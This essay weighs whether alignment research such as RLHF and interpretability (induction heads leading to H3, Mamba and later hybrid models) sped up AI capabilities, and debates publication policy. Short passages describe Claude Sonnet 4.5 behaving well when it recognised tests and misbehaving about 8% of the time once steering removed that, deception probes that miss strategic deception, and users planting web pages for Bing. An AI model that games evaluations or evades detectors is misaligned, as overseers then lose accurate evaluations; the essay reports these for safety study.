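| Habryka | Extra investment in AI because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion |
| Habryka | How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | How much sooner AGI arrives because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano | How much sooner AGI arrives because of his own work in 2017–2020 | A few days |

None of these estimates is for RLHF itself. Habryka and Christiano differ by a factor of four or more on ChatGPT, and by much more on RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figure comes to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which implies that RLHF accounts for almost none of his one to four weeks. The difference matters for the weighing in the previous section. If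 ten years of safety work remain, that work would have to go about 0.1% faster to make up for four lost days, and about 1.5% faster to make up for eight lost weeks.

The estimates also take the language model as given, although the wish to do RLHF was one reason for building bigger ones. In *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving recalls that his team struggled to make language models obey instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic, also justified scaling up partly as a way to help alignment research. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this at the time. Christiano said the strongest charge against people like him was that safety-minded researchers had helped to train language models at all, which he thought mattered more than RLHF. That seems right. RLHF might have been worth speeding up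 AI by a few weeks, but that estimate leaves out the same group's work on training language models, which was the larger part of what they did.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Two comparisons might show how well a company could have done without RLHF. The first is between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI says it trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests that suggested a real but modest improvement. One reader who had tried to talk with 002 was unimpressed and found ChatGPT better almost at once.

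The comparison has several problems. OpenAI said that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so 003 may have had better data as well as a different method. 002 had already learned from human ratings, which some people count as RLHF in a broad sense, so the comparison can show only what reinforcement learning added beyond that. ChatGPT came out a few days after 003, so no one can say whether 003 would have caused a sensation without a chat window.

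The second comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which launched in February 2023, called itself Sydney, and soon became known for bizarre and hostile replies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF. Habryka treated it as a test of the next best alternative to RLHF and judged the result "economically unviable". If they were right, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

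That is too much to conclude from Bing. The account of its training was a guess. Bing could also search the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find, a problem ChatGPT did not have. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the training badly, because Bing repeated itself in ways that two models trained without RLHF, 002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, did not. Habryka doubted that better data would fix this and offered to bet on it. Character.AI, whose role-playing chatbots impressed many people, might be evidence for the other side, but nobody in the discussion knew whether it used RLHF.

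Still, Bing did suggest why Christiano and Habryka could disagree about similar models. RLHF may only slightly improve results on tests of typical answers but do much more to prevent terrible ones, which matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Imitation learning could then be nearly as good as RLHF on average and still be a much worse basis for a product. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, though the evidence is thin.

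Even if RLHF was essential, someone else might soon have developed it. Christiano thought that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

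The same difficulty arises with other companies. Anthropic's version of RLHF came from former OpenAI staff. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but the work was led by Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later recalled that he had not expected Sparrow's method to work because it "seemed too easy", and concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His account is good evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, and some evidence that a leading laboratory would have been slower to try it without people from the alignment field.

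Ngo points out that this weakens the argument from inevitability. Suppose three teams are each about to build the same thing. If one stops, the other two carry on and little changes, so each team can truthfully say that its counterfactual impact is close to zero. If all three stop, years may pass before anyone else builds it, so the group's impact can be large even though each team's is small. Whether "someone else will do it" is a good excuse therefore depends on who else would do it. Here it was often a colleague or former colleague who had the same worries and made the same excuse.

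But researchers outside the alignment field also worked on the idea. Christiano and colleagues cited many earlier papers on learning from human preferences, and by 2019 other groups had used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue. Companies also had an obvious reason to want models that followed instructions. Somebody would surely have developed RLHF or a substitute eventually, but it is much less certain that they would have done so by November 2022.

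### If it was inevitable, so were its benefits

Another commenter told Christiano that his work did neither harm nor good if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that it was harmful if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves of the commenter's argument. He replied that most research only makes things happen sooner or somewhat differently, and that this can matter a great deal. By the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would have no effect on AGI, because somebody would have done it eventually. He added that even if nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to weigh the harm against the benefit before calling the work harmful overall.

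He was right on both points, but his answer also limits how much he can defend his work by saying RLHF was inevitable. If his work brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward a year of benefits along with a year of harms. Anyone who discounts the harms because RLHF was coming anyway has to discount the benefits too.

Christiano gave a reason why starting early on RLHF could have helped alignment research without speeding up AI by much. His team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, when it could help alignment research but made little difference to profits. By the time it mattered commercially, other people would have been ready to do it. If so, the early start was nearly all benefit. This is the best form of his argument, but it depends on alignment researchers having made good use of the early years, and by his own account the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF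 did not work on the models of the time. If researchers had to wait for larger models anyway, the early start helped them less than he had hoped.

### The overhang argument in 2026

Part of Christiano's overhang argument was that people were bound to realise how good language models had become, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT moved the boom forward by a few months at most, and the world lost only what it would have done with those months.

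His other point was that high spending early leaves less room for a sudden increase later. By 2025 few people would have called the level of spending low-hanging fruit. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of that year, and five technology companies together were spending more on capital projects than the whole world invested in oil and natural gas production. Much of this money buys the chips and data centres whose scarcity was supposed to slow progress later, and ChatGPT helped persuade investors to spend it.

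Ngo's other objection concerns a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. Several people who think about AI safety now take this scenario seriously. If it is possible, Ngo argues, then work that people justified as using up spare hardware has brought it closer. He doesn't expect it to happen, but he argues that people who do can no longer use that justification.

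Commenters on his essay defended a narrower version of the claim. One wrote that nobody had denied that faster progress would bring AGI sooner. The claim was that the final stage would take longer if it began sooner, because the world would have less computing power at that point. That would be true of a software-only singularity too, and a slower final stage could be valuable if governments and safety researchers do their most useful work during it. Another commenter suggested that without ChatGPT's release, AGI might have arrived much later and then developed much faster.

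Ngo's objection does not defeat this version of the argument, but this version holds only if the final stage begins while hardware is still scarce. One person replied that AI now seems likely to reach that stage within two or three years, during the steepest part of the hardware build-up, which would make the attempts to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. A commenter who had once found the argument extremely convincing came to doubt it, reasoning that if the boom had started four years later, the extra years of chip improvements would not have made progress much faster. A third person still defended the argument, saying that companies would have rushed to build hardware whenever the race began, and would have built it faster the later they started.

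All of them compare the present with a world in which the boom came later, and nobody can observe how fast that boom would have been. Since January 2023, however, the early boom has not left AI companies short of room to grow. So anyone who defends new research by saying it will use up an overhang now has to name the input that will run out and explain why investors won't pay to make more of it.

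## Interpretability findings that were used to design new models

Companies could adopt RLHF almost unchanged. Interpretability research helps capabilities less directly, because it mostly produces knowledge about existing models. In 2023 the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan named three ways it might help. An attempt to make a network easier to understand could also improve its performance. A finding could give someone else the idea for a better model. Interpretability tools could also speed up other people's experiments, for example by revealing whether a model has learned a particular concept, so that developers find out sooner whether their training worked.

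Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no example of the first. The closest was SoLU, a component from Anthropic that made models somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. But they knew of two recent papers on model design whose authors had confirmed that Anthropic's study of induction heads was a core motivation. The better known, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* by Fu and colleagues, introduced a component called H3. People in AI safety had worried about it on Twitter, which was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote about publication.

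### How an induction head works

Suppose a language model is given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. "Sat" is a good guess because it followed "cat" earlier. The general rule is to predict B after A B ... A. The rule works for any A and B, so a model can apply it to names and phrases that weren't in its training data.

Transformers carry out this rule with attention, which lets the model use information from earlier in the text. At each word, the model computes a query, which works like a search term, and a key, which works like a label. When a query matches the key of an earlier word, the model copies information from that word. Each attention head performs one such search, and every layer has many heads.

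The rule takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head looks one word back from every position and copies what it finds. The word "sat" now carries a note that it came after "cat".
2. In a later layer, a head working at the second "cat" searches for a word with that note. It finds "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

The second head, the induction head, depends on the first head's output, so induction heads appear in models with two layers but not in models with one.

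To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues fed models repeated random sequences, which the models could not predict from remembered phrases. They measured learning from context by comparing a model's prediction error on the 500th token (a word or part of one) of a text with its error on the 50th. Most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, at the same time as the heads. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted too. The team was interested in this partly for safety reasons, because dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly during training.

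Later work supports the causal claim for somewhat larger models, at least on an artificial task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters made their predictions of made-up sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

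### Why designers wanted to replace attention

Attention is expensive for long texts because the model compares every token with every earlier one. If a text has n tokens, the work grows in proportion to n². A state space model avoids these comparisons. It keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at every token:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at token i, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. If the matrices are the same at every token, a standard mathematical shortcut, the fast Fourier transform, gives all the outputs in a number of steps proportional to n log n. The difference is small for a paragraph and enormous for a shelf of books:

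| Tokens (n) | n² | n log₂ n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 8,000 | 64 million | 104,000 | 620 |
| 64,000 | 4.1 billion | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |

These figures measure the number of steps, not how long each step takes. Engineers had spent years making attention run well on AI chips, and in 2022 state space models were often slower in practice despite needing fewer steps. They were also worse at language. A state space model has to compress everything it has read into a state of fixed size, and it may lose a word that matters later.

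### What H3 changed

Fu and colleagues wanted to know what state space models lacked, so they turned the induction head into a test. A model reads 30 symbols, one of which is a special marker. The marker appears again at the end, and the model has to name the symbol that followed it the first time. They also used an older test, associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". They trained tiny two-layer models on 5,000 examples and compared attention with H3 and two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces:

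| Test | Random guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86% | 78% | 99.8% | 100% |

From the failures of the older designs, the team concluded that state space models lacked two abilities. They could not reliably remember what came after a particular event, and they could not compare tokens from different parts of a text. H3 supplies both by stacking two state space models and multiplying their outputs by other signals:

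output = Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three learned versions of the input, named after the query, key and value in attention. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and "a" appears again later. The shift component stores recent tokens, so it still holds "a" when "3" arrives. The first multiplication passes "3" on because "a" came just before it. The diagonal component then stores "3" for the rest of the text, and the last multiplication outputs it when "a" reappears.

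The design closely resembles an induction head. Its shift component does the job of the first attention head, which records the previous token. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues work out how attention would solve associative recall, and the first layer of their solution approximates the same shift.

The new layer also helped with real text. The team trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same web pages and compared their perplexity, where lower is better. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options it has for the next token.

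| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Larger versions with two attention layers also did well. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large public dataset, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 55.5 when given three examples of each task, compared with 51.9 for GPT-Neo and 53.0 for OPT, another transformer. A smaller hybrid, with 1.3 billion parameters, generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

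H3 without any attention was much less impressive. Its perplexity was within 0.4 points of the transformer's, but a 125-million-parameter version averaged 40.4 on SuperGLUE with no examples in the prompt, about ten points below a transformer of the same size.

### Hyena and Mamba

Two months later, several of the same researchers tried to replace attention entirely. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) cited the induction heads study as part of the evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do. The researchers made the induction and recall tests harder, partly by enlarging the vocabulary, and used them to work out which properties of attention a replacement would need. Hyena alternates long convolutions, which mix information from across the text, with multiplications like those in H3. H3 is a special case of Hyena.

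At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. It was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000. These speedups are far below the 620 and 4,000 times that would be expected from the number of steps each method takes.

The most influential design, Mamba, appeared in December 2023. Gu and Dao (2023) identified a weakness in earlier state space models, which apply the same update to every token and so can't store some tokens and ignore others. Mamba computes parts of the update from the current token, so it can store a name and ignore the filler around it. Gu and Dao wrote that they built this on intuition from two artificial tasks, the induction test and a task in which a model must copy certain tokens and skip the rest.

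After this change, the update was no longer the same at every step, so Mamba could not use the Fourier shortcut. It instead used an algorithm fitted to the memory of AI chips, and its computation grows only in proportion to the sequence length, n. Mamba solved the induction test on sequences of more than a million tokens. A 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba models generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

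### How much credit interpretability deserves

Several parts of H3 and Mamba did not depend on Anthropic's study of induction heads. State space models and attempts to reduce the computation attention requires both existed before anyone published on induction heads. H3's multiplications came from linear attention, a 2020 approximation that replaces the comparisons between tokens with a running summary. Associative recall came from a 2016 paper. Mamba's selective memory resembles the gates that controlled what earlier recurrent networks kept. Much of the speed came from code written for particular chips, and Fu and colleagues called their own such code critical for reaching billions of parameters.

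The study did supply a better test than associative recall. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, Gated State Spaces scored 71 on associative recall but only 2 on the induction test, and S4D scored 81 and 32. A team with only the older test might have thought the existing designs were nearly good enough. The induction test also took very little compute, since it needed thousands of short examples, whereas each comparison on web pages took 50 billion tokens of training. Hobbhahn and Chan's second and third routes overlap here, because the finding that inspired the new layer also gave its designers a quick way to test alternatives.

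The perplexity results suggest that the new H3 layer mattered less than the publicity around it implied. Replacing Gated State Spaces with H3 improved perplexity by 3 points when the model had no attention, but by only 0.2 points when it had two attention layers. Adding two attention layers to the Gated State Spaces model improved perplexity by 4.2 points, enough to beat the transformer. Attention layers perform induction well, so a model with a few of them gains little from a second component that does the same thing. The original work on Gated State Spaces had already included experiments that mixed the two kinds of layer.

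That is one comparison of small models, and a better layer might matter more in large ones. Still, Anthropic's study seems unlikely to have brought these designs forward by years, because the researchers were already working on state space models, knew that recall was a weakness, and had another test for it. The study probably shortened and focused their search.

### Whether the advance lasted

When the H3 paper came up on LessWrong in 2023, Chan replied that, as far as he knew, interpretability had led to no real advance in capabilities, especially none that persisted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods that exploit more computation keep beating methods that build in researchers' own understanding. The exceptions that came up in the discussion were attention and a few components in nearly all modern networks, such as connections that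 let information skip a layer. Chan did not conclude that people should publish everything, since a rare success could still have a large effect.

In 2023 this was a reasonable view of H3, whose largest version had 2.7 billion parameters. The descendants of these designs have since become much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as H3. Most of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a state of fixed size. The architecture writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) describes K3 in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier model, Kimi Linear.

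Kimi K3 descends fairly directly from H3. Mamba's basic block combines the H3 design with another standard component. Its successor, Mamba-2, was the starting point for Gated DeltaNet. According to *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), Gated DeltaNet is better than Mamba-2 at learning associations between keys and values. Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what the model forgets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Kimi Linear* (2025) and reported that their hybrid was the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. But this family also descends from linear attention, which did not come from the study of induction heads.

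Other developers have made similar choices. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, list Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released hybrids, and *SpectralShift* (2026) adds MiniMax-01. All of them keep some full attention, and some keep proportionally more of it than H3 did:

| Model | Cheaper layer | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| H3 hybrid, 2.7 billion parameters (2022) | H3 | 2 of 32 |
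| Granite-4.0-H (2025) | Mamba-2 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 |

The ratio for Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot's release text, which the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 published as *Kimi K3开放日*.

Hybrid models appeal to companies because they are fast. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention that is about as accurate as other leading open models. In a test with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, it generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. NVIDIA wants this speed for agents that work on their own for long periods, the kind of AI that worries safety researchers most. Not all of the speedup comes from Mamba, because the models differ in several other ways and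 NVIDIA ran its own model on different software from the rest.

Kimi K3 is harder to assess for a similar reason. In its launch post, Kimi estimates that the model gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as Kimi K2 did, but this figure combines the effects of the new attention layers with those of other changes to the architecture, training and data. By Kimi's own account, K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models at the time. Their developers have not published the architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids too.

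Chan's view therefore no longer holds for this family of designs, which has lasted at close to frontier scale. It holds up better for H3 itself, since none of these developers uses the H3 layer and Mamba replaced its fixed machinery with a more flexible, learned mechanism, as the Bitter Lesson would predict. H3's shift component may have survived, since Gu and Dao describe it as a standard local convolution and Kimi's diagram of its attention layer also includes convolutions. But designers could easily have added a standard convolution without knowing about induction heads.

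Researchers kept using the recall tests after the layer itself fell out of use. *Gated Delta Networks* still lists better recall among its main achievements, and recall is also why designers keep some full attention. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B lists of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key, a task much like the associative recall test but with ordinary words. They cut the network off after each layer in turn. Its ability to find the right value stayed at chance until they included a particular full-attention layer, then jumped to about two-thirds of the complete model's level.

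The layers that use less compute turned out to prepare the search. The team took the output of one block of these layers from a prompt asking about "banana" and inserted it while the model processed a prompt asking about "ginger". In 99 of 100 such pairs, the model answered the question from the first prompt. Zeng and colleagues add that a designer who knows what each layer does can tell which ones can be removed or rebuilt without breaking recall. The team works at universities in Hong Kong and presents this as a contribution to model design, without mentioning safety as a motive. Other people would go on producing such findings even if safety researchers stopped publishing them.

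### Other examples

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) responds to the complaint that interpretability never improves models. He says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3, and to BASED, another efficient design. His oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to and used it to find a classifier that beat the best existing ones.

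Potts also mentions register tokens, which are blank extra inputs to a vision model. Researchers found that large vision models were using unimportant patches of an image, such as bits of sky, as scratch space. Giving the models spare tokens improved them. Language models have a related quirk called attention sinks, which are tokens that often receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning, such as the first token in a text. Potts writes that sustained study of such patterns has led to many fundamental improvements. He also credits careful analysis of how transformers represent word order with helping make very long inputs possible.

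Fu and colleagues' results partly support his claim about H3. The induction test led them to a better state space layer, but most of the improvement over transformers came from adding attention. His list is long partly because he counts informal analysis, guided by intuition and trial and error, as interpretability. By that definition, nearly every good engineer does some interpretability work. Most of his examples came from people trying to make models work better, so they are weak evidence about the effects of safety researchers' publications.

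In August 2025, Potts could list many cases in which interpretability had improved models, but he could not point to a single success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. Potts is enthusiastic about the field and expects this to change, but his account implies that interpretability had so far done more for capabilities than for safety.

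### Steering and training

Some researchers use what they learn about a model's internals to change its behaviour directly. In activation addition, for instance, they find a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to some trait, then push the numbers along it while the model runs. One participant in the 2023 discussion of H3 said this was the only new alignment method he knew of that had come from interpretability. Others replied with further examples: a similar technique that grew out of research on a model trained to play Othello, and methods for editing the facts stored in a model. Potts counts better steering among the ways interpretability has improved models. Steering can be both an alignment method and a product improvement because a developer can use the same control to make a model more honest or more useful to customers.

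Researchers can also use interpretability during training. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the induction heads study, suggested in 2023 that it could assist RLHF. He expected this to help both alignment and capabilities, but thought it was important to practise anyway. He wanted to learn whether it would work or would just break the interpretability methods and make the model's failures more subtle.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended keeping some safety tests in reserve because of a related worry. If tools that detect deception were published, developers might train their models until the tools detected nothing, and end up with models that deceived people in ways nobody had thought to look for. This argument for secrecy would apply even if publishing the tests did nothing to speed up AI.

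## Whether understanding a model well enough to align it also means being able to improve it

By 2023, interpretability research had done very little to help people build stronger models. Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring. They thought it likely that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools produce better insights of both kinds. If so, interpretability may have contributed little to capabilities only because its tools are still weak, and it will contribute more as it becomes more useful for alignment.

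Proportionality means that s and k, the speed-ups to safety and capabilities defined earlier, grow by the same factor as interpretability tools improve. That alone doesn't make interpretability dangerous. If s is comfortably larger than k for a weak tool, it will be for a strong one too, and the strong one is even more worth publishing. To argue for secrecy, one must also claim either that the ratio was always bad but the speed-ups were too small to notice, or that the gains to capabilities will come first.

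### Writing GPT-2 by hand

Among the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, set the most demanding standard for success. He thought that to align language models properly and detect deception, researchers probably need to understand them roughly well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that is about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He also expected this understanding to improve capabilities massively, because people had found the current designs mostly by guesswork and he saw little sign that these came close to what the hardware and data allow.

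In the discussion that followed, he said of neural network theory that "it's all one tech tree". He expected it to be like quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. Some insights might help alignment a little more than capabilities, but he doubted that anyone could identify them beforehand, and often the field would find out only years after publication. He also thought that aiming a powerful system is probably harder than creating one, so anyone who solves alignment will already have worked out most of how to build AGI.

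The nuclear comparison is less one-sided than this suggests, because technologies based on the same theory can still be told apart. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations but only nine have bombs, partly because a bomb needs much purer material and inspectors know what to look for. However, AI has no obvious equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to monitor.

It's also unclear how much an engineer would learn from a complete explanation of GPT-2. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from the team that Neel Nanda leads, suggests that networks have some legible structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on understanding the structure but little on the tail. If most of a model's skill lies in the tail, the full explanation would be enormous, and more training might be an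 easier way to improve the model than reading it. If a few compact algorithms account for most of the skill, Bushnaq's worry is much more serious. Designers did make use of one such algorithm, the induction head.

Bushnaq has kept working towards something like his original standard. In July 2026 he posted a challenge to hand-code the weights of a network that memorises sequences efficiently.

In 2023, Nate Soares guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He wanted the field to grow and thought secrecy would get in the way. But he expected that if the research succeeded well enough to matter, it would lead to serious capabilities improvements before it saved anybody, and would need to go private before that happened. He accepted that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even if it brought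 AGI closer, but suspected that in practice it would not.

Publishing now and stopping later depends on somebody noticing when to stop. If Bushnaq is right that people recognise the dangerous insights only in hindsight, they will notice too late. The induction heads study looked like an analysis of existing models when it came out, and its use in designing H3 became public nine months later.

### Two imaginary tools

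One participant in the 2023 discussion asked whether the others would publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in easily understood terms. The reply was that the case was unclear but also unusual, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up interpretability, and this tool would have more or less completed that research.

Safety researchers could use an interpretability tool to look for hidden goals and to check whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. Engineers could use the same tool to find out which parts of the network are idle, which skills the training failed to teach, and which mechanisms are worth building in from the start. There are far more engineers than safety researchers, and they can check the tool's explanations more easily. If an explanation misleads an engineer, the next model's poor scores will reveal the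 mistake. A safety researcher who reads that a model has no hidden goal may have no other way to check.

Whether an interpretability tool helps safety or capabilities more depends on how reliable it is. If it never makes mistakes, safety probably gains more, because engineers could have found many of the same improvements by trial and error, while safety researchers had no substitute. If it is right nine times out of ten, engineers may well gain more. This is a reason to doubt that the two gains are strictly proportional. It is also an uncomfortable possibility, because tools will presumably be fairly good before they are very good, so engineers may gain more at first.

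Plans for interpretability tools include both aligning models and improving them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, and would bet on having one within five to ten years. It would look for deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get round safeguards, as well as the model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses". He adds that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially where customers will pay for explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, may be legally required to explain their decisions.

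A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a single property from a model's internal numbers. Hobbhahn and Chan thought detection methods of this kind carried less risk than foundational insights, because they seldom suggest new architectures or ways of training. A probe that detects only deception would still have commercial value, since customers don't want a coding agent that lies about having run its tests. But it would help safety more than capabilities, because it would make the agent more trustworthy without giving anyone much idea how to build a cleverer one.

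Bushnaq could answer that nobody can build a reliable deception probe without something close to the first tool. Existing probes aren't clear counterexamples, and in February 2026 Nanda wrote that there were no lie detectors he trusted. His team had already warned that a detector might score very well on a benchmark by catching models that explicitly think about lying, and still miss strategic deception.

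Another case Google DeepMind describes is better evidence that partial understanding can help safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction associated with being tested from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they used steering to subtract that direction, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

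They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and it is hard to see how the result would help anyone build a stronger one. It is also the kind of safety success that Potts had been unable to name in August 2025. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of what the team then observed. Nanda's team considered this and thought it unlikely. It is harder to know whether such a simple method would work on a model that was trying to conceal what it knew.

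### Reasons to publish anyway

Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that most advances in capabilities had come from broad insights combined with trial and error, and few from a detailed understanding of networks. Developers who can make progress this way have less to gain from understanding than safety researchers, who can't rely on trial and error to the same extent because a failed attempt to remove deception may look exactly like a successful one. That is a good argument for publishing, but Bushnaq used the same history to argue that guesswork must have missed many improvements, and neither side can measure how many are left.

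Stephen Casper, another of the researchers they asked, said that many interpretability methods make networks easier to read but worse at their tasks. His examples included dividing a network into modules and forcing information through bottlenecks. He allowed for exceptions, such as tools for editing models. His point holds for networks designed to be readable, but not for tools that study a finished model, which don't change its performance. Bushnaq and Soares were mainly worried about those tools. The methods Casper listed impose an alignment tax, and Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently readable models will become cheap enough for leading developers to use, so the research that is safest to publish is also the least likely to affect the most powerful systems.

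Some insights might make models both more capable and easier to understand. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. Hobbhahn and Chan imagined a breakthrough on superposition that made transformers cheaper to run and easier to understand. They thought a world that progressed this way might be better than one that relied on scale and guesswork. One participant would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if by then everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and actually did so.

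Others doubted that the models would stay readable. Someone could build an AGI that nobody understands from well-understood parts. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves expected engineers to modify a readable design by trial and error until it was no longer readable. This is consistent with what happened after H3, whose descendants developers adopted mainly for speed. Researchers then had to study Qwen3.5's internals to find out how its layers share the work of recalling a word.

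Since then researchers have partly solved superposition, using sparse autoencoders, which look for combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. Hobbhahn and Chan had guessed that a solution of this type was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, although even a small model may contain a billion. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on the method and was disappointed. They had expected classifiers built on these concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The method also did poorly at making models forget things. These results give some reassurance that the method won't do much to speed up AI, but only some, because Hobbhahn and Chan would have expected a tool that disappoints on safety to be harmless.

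Nanda accepted in 2023 that the two kinds of usefulness were "pretty correlated", but he still opposed secrecy. He thought getting good at interpretability was crucial for alignment, and that the field was bad at it. If it stayed bad, he thought people should give up and do something else, so it made sense to plan for success. He also considered "do no harm" too high a standard and thought newcomers in particular worried far too much. Another respondent, who gave his name only as Richard, wanted almost all of this work published because he thought so many other things mattered more.

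Nanda suggested asking before publication whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher in a way that does not lead to better understanding of models. This test would rule out a paper that was really about making training faster, but probably not the induction heads study, which both helped capabilities research and improved understanding of models. He gave that study as an example of the direct effects that concerned him.

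### Studying values instead of mechanisms

If the ratio differs from one project to another, researchers can try to pick projects where it is better. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a post about H3, recommended studying what models value and how to influence it. The commenter contrasted Anthropic's general research on transformers, which designers had used, with activation addition, which came from a group specifically interested in values. General research turns up whatever is easiest to find, and the commenter thought most of this would help capabilities. The commenter therefore expected solving superposition to do more harm than good unless AGI was close. Ambitious work could continue, as long as researchers were selective about which results they released.

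One reply was that this doesn't follow even if capabilities are easier. A single workable alignment method could be enormously valuable when hardly anyone knows how to align models, whereas another way to improve them may add nothing when people already know many. The commenter's argument must therefore assume that general insights are better than the ones engineers already have. Research on narrow topics can carry risks too. Another commenter worried that studying when models show awareness of their own situation would help somebody give them more of it.

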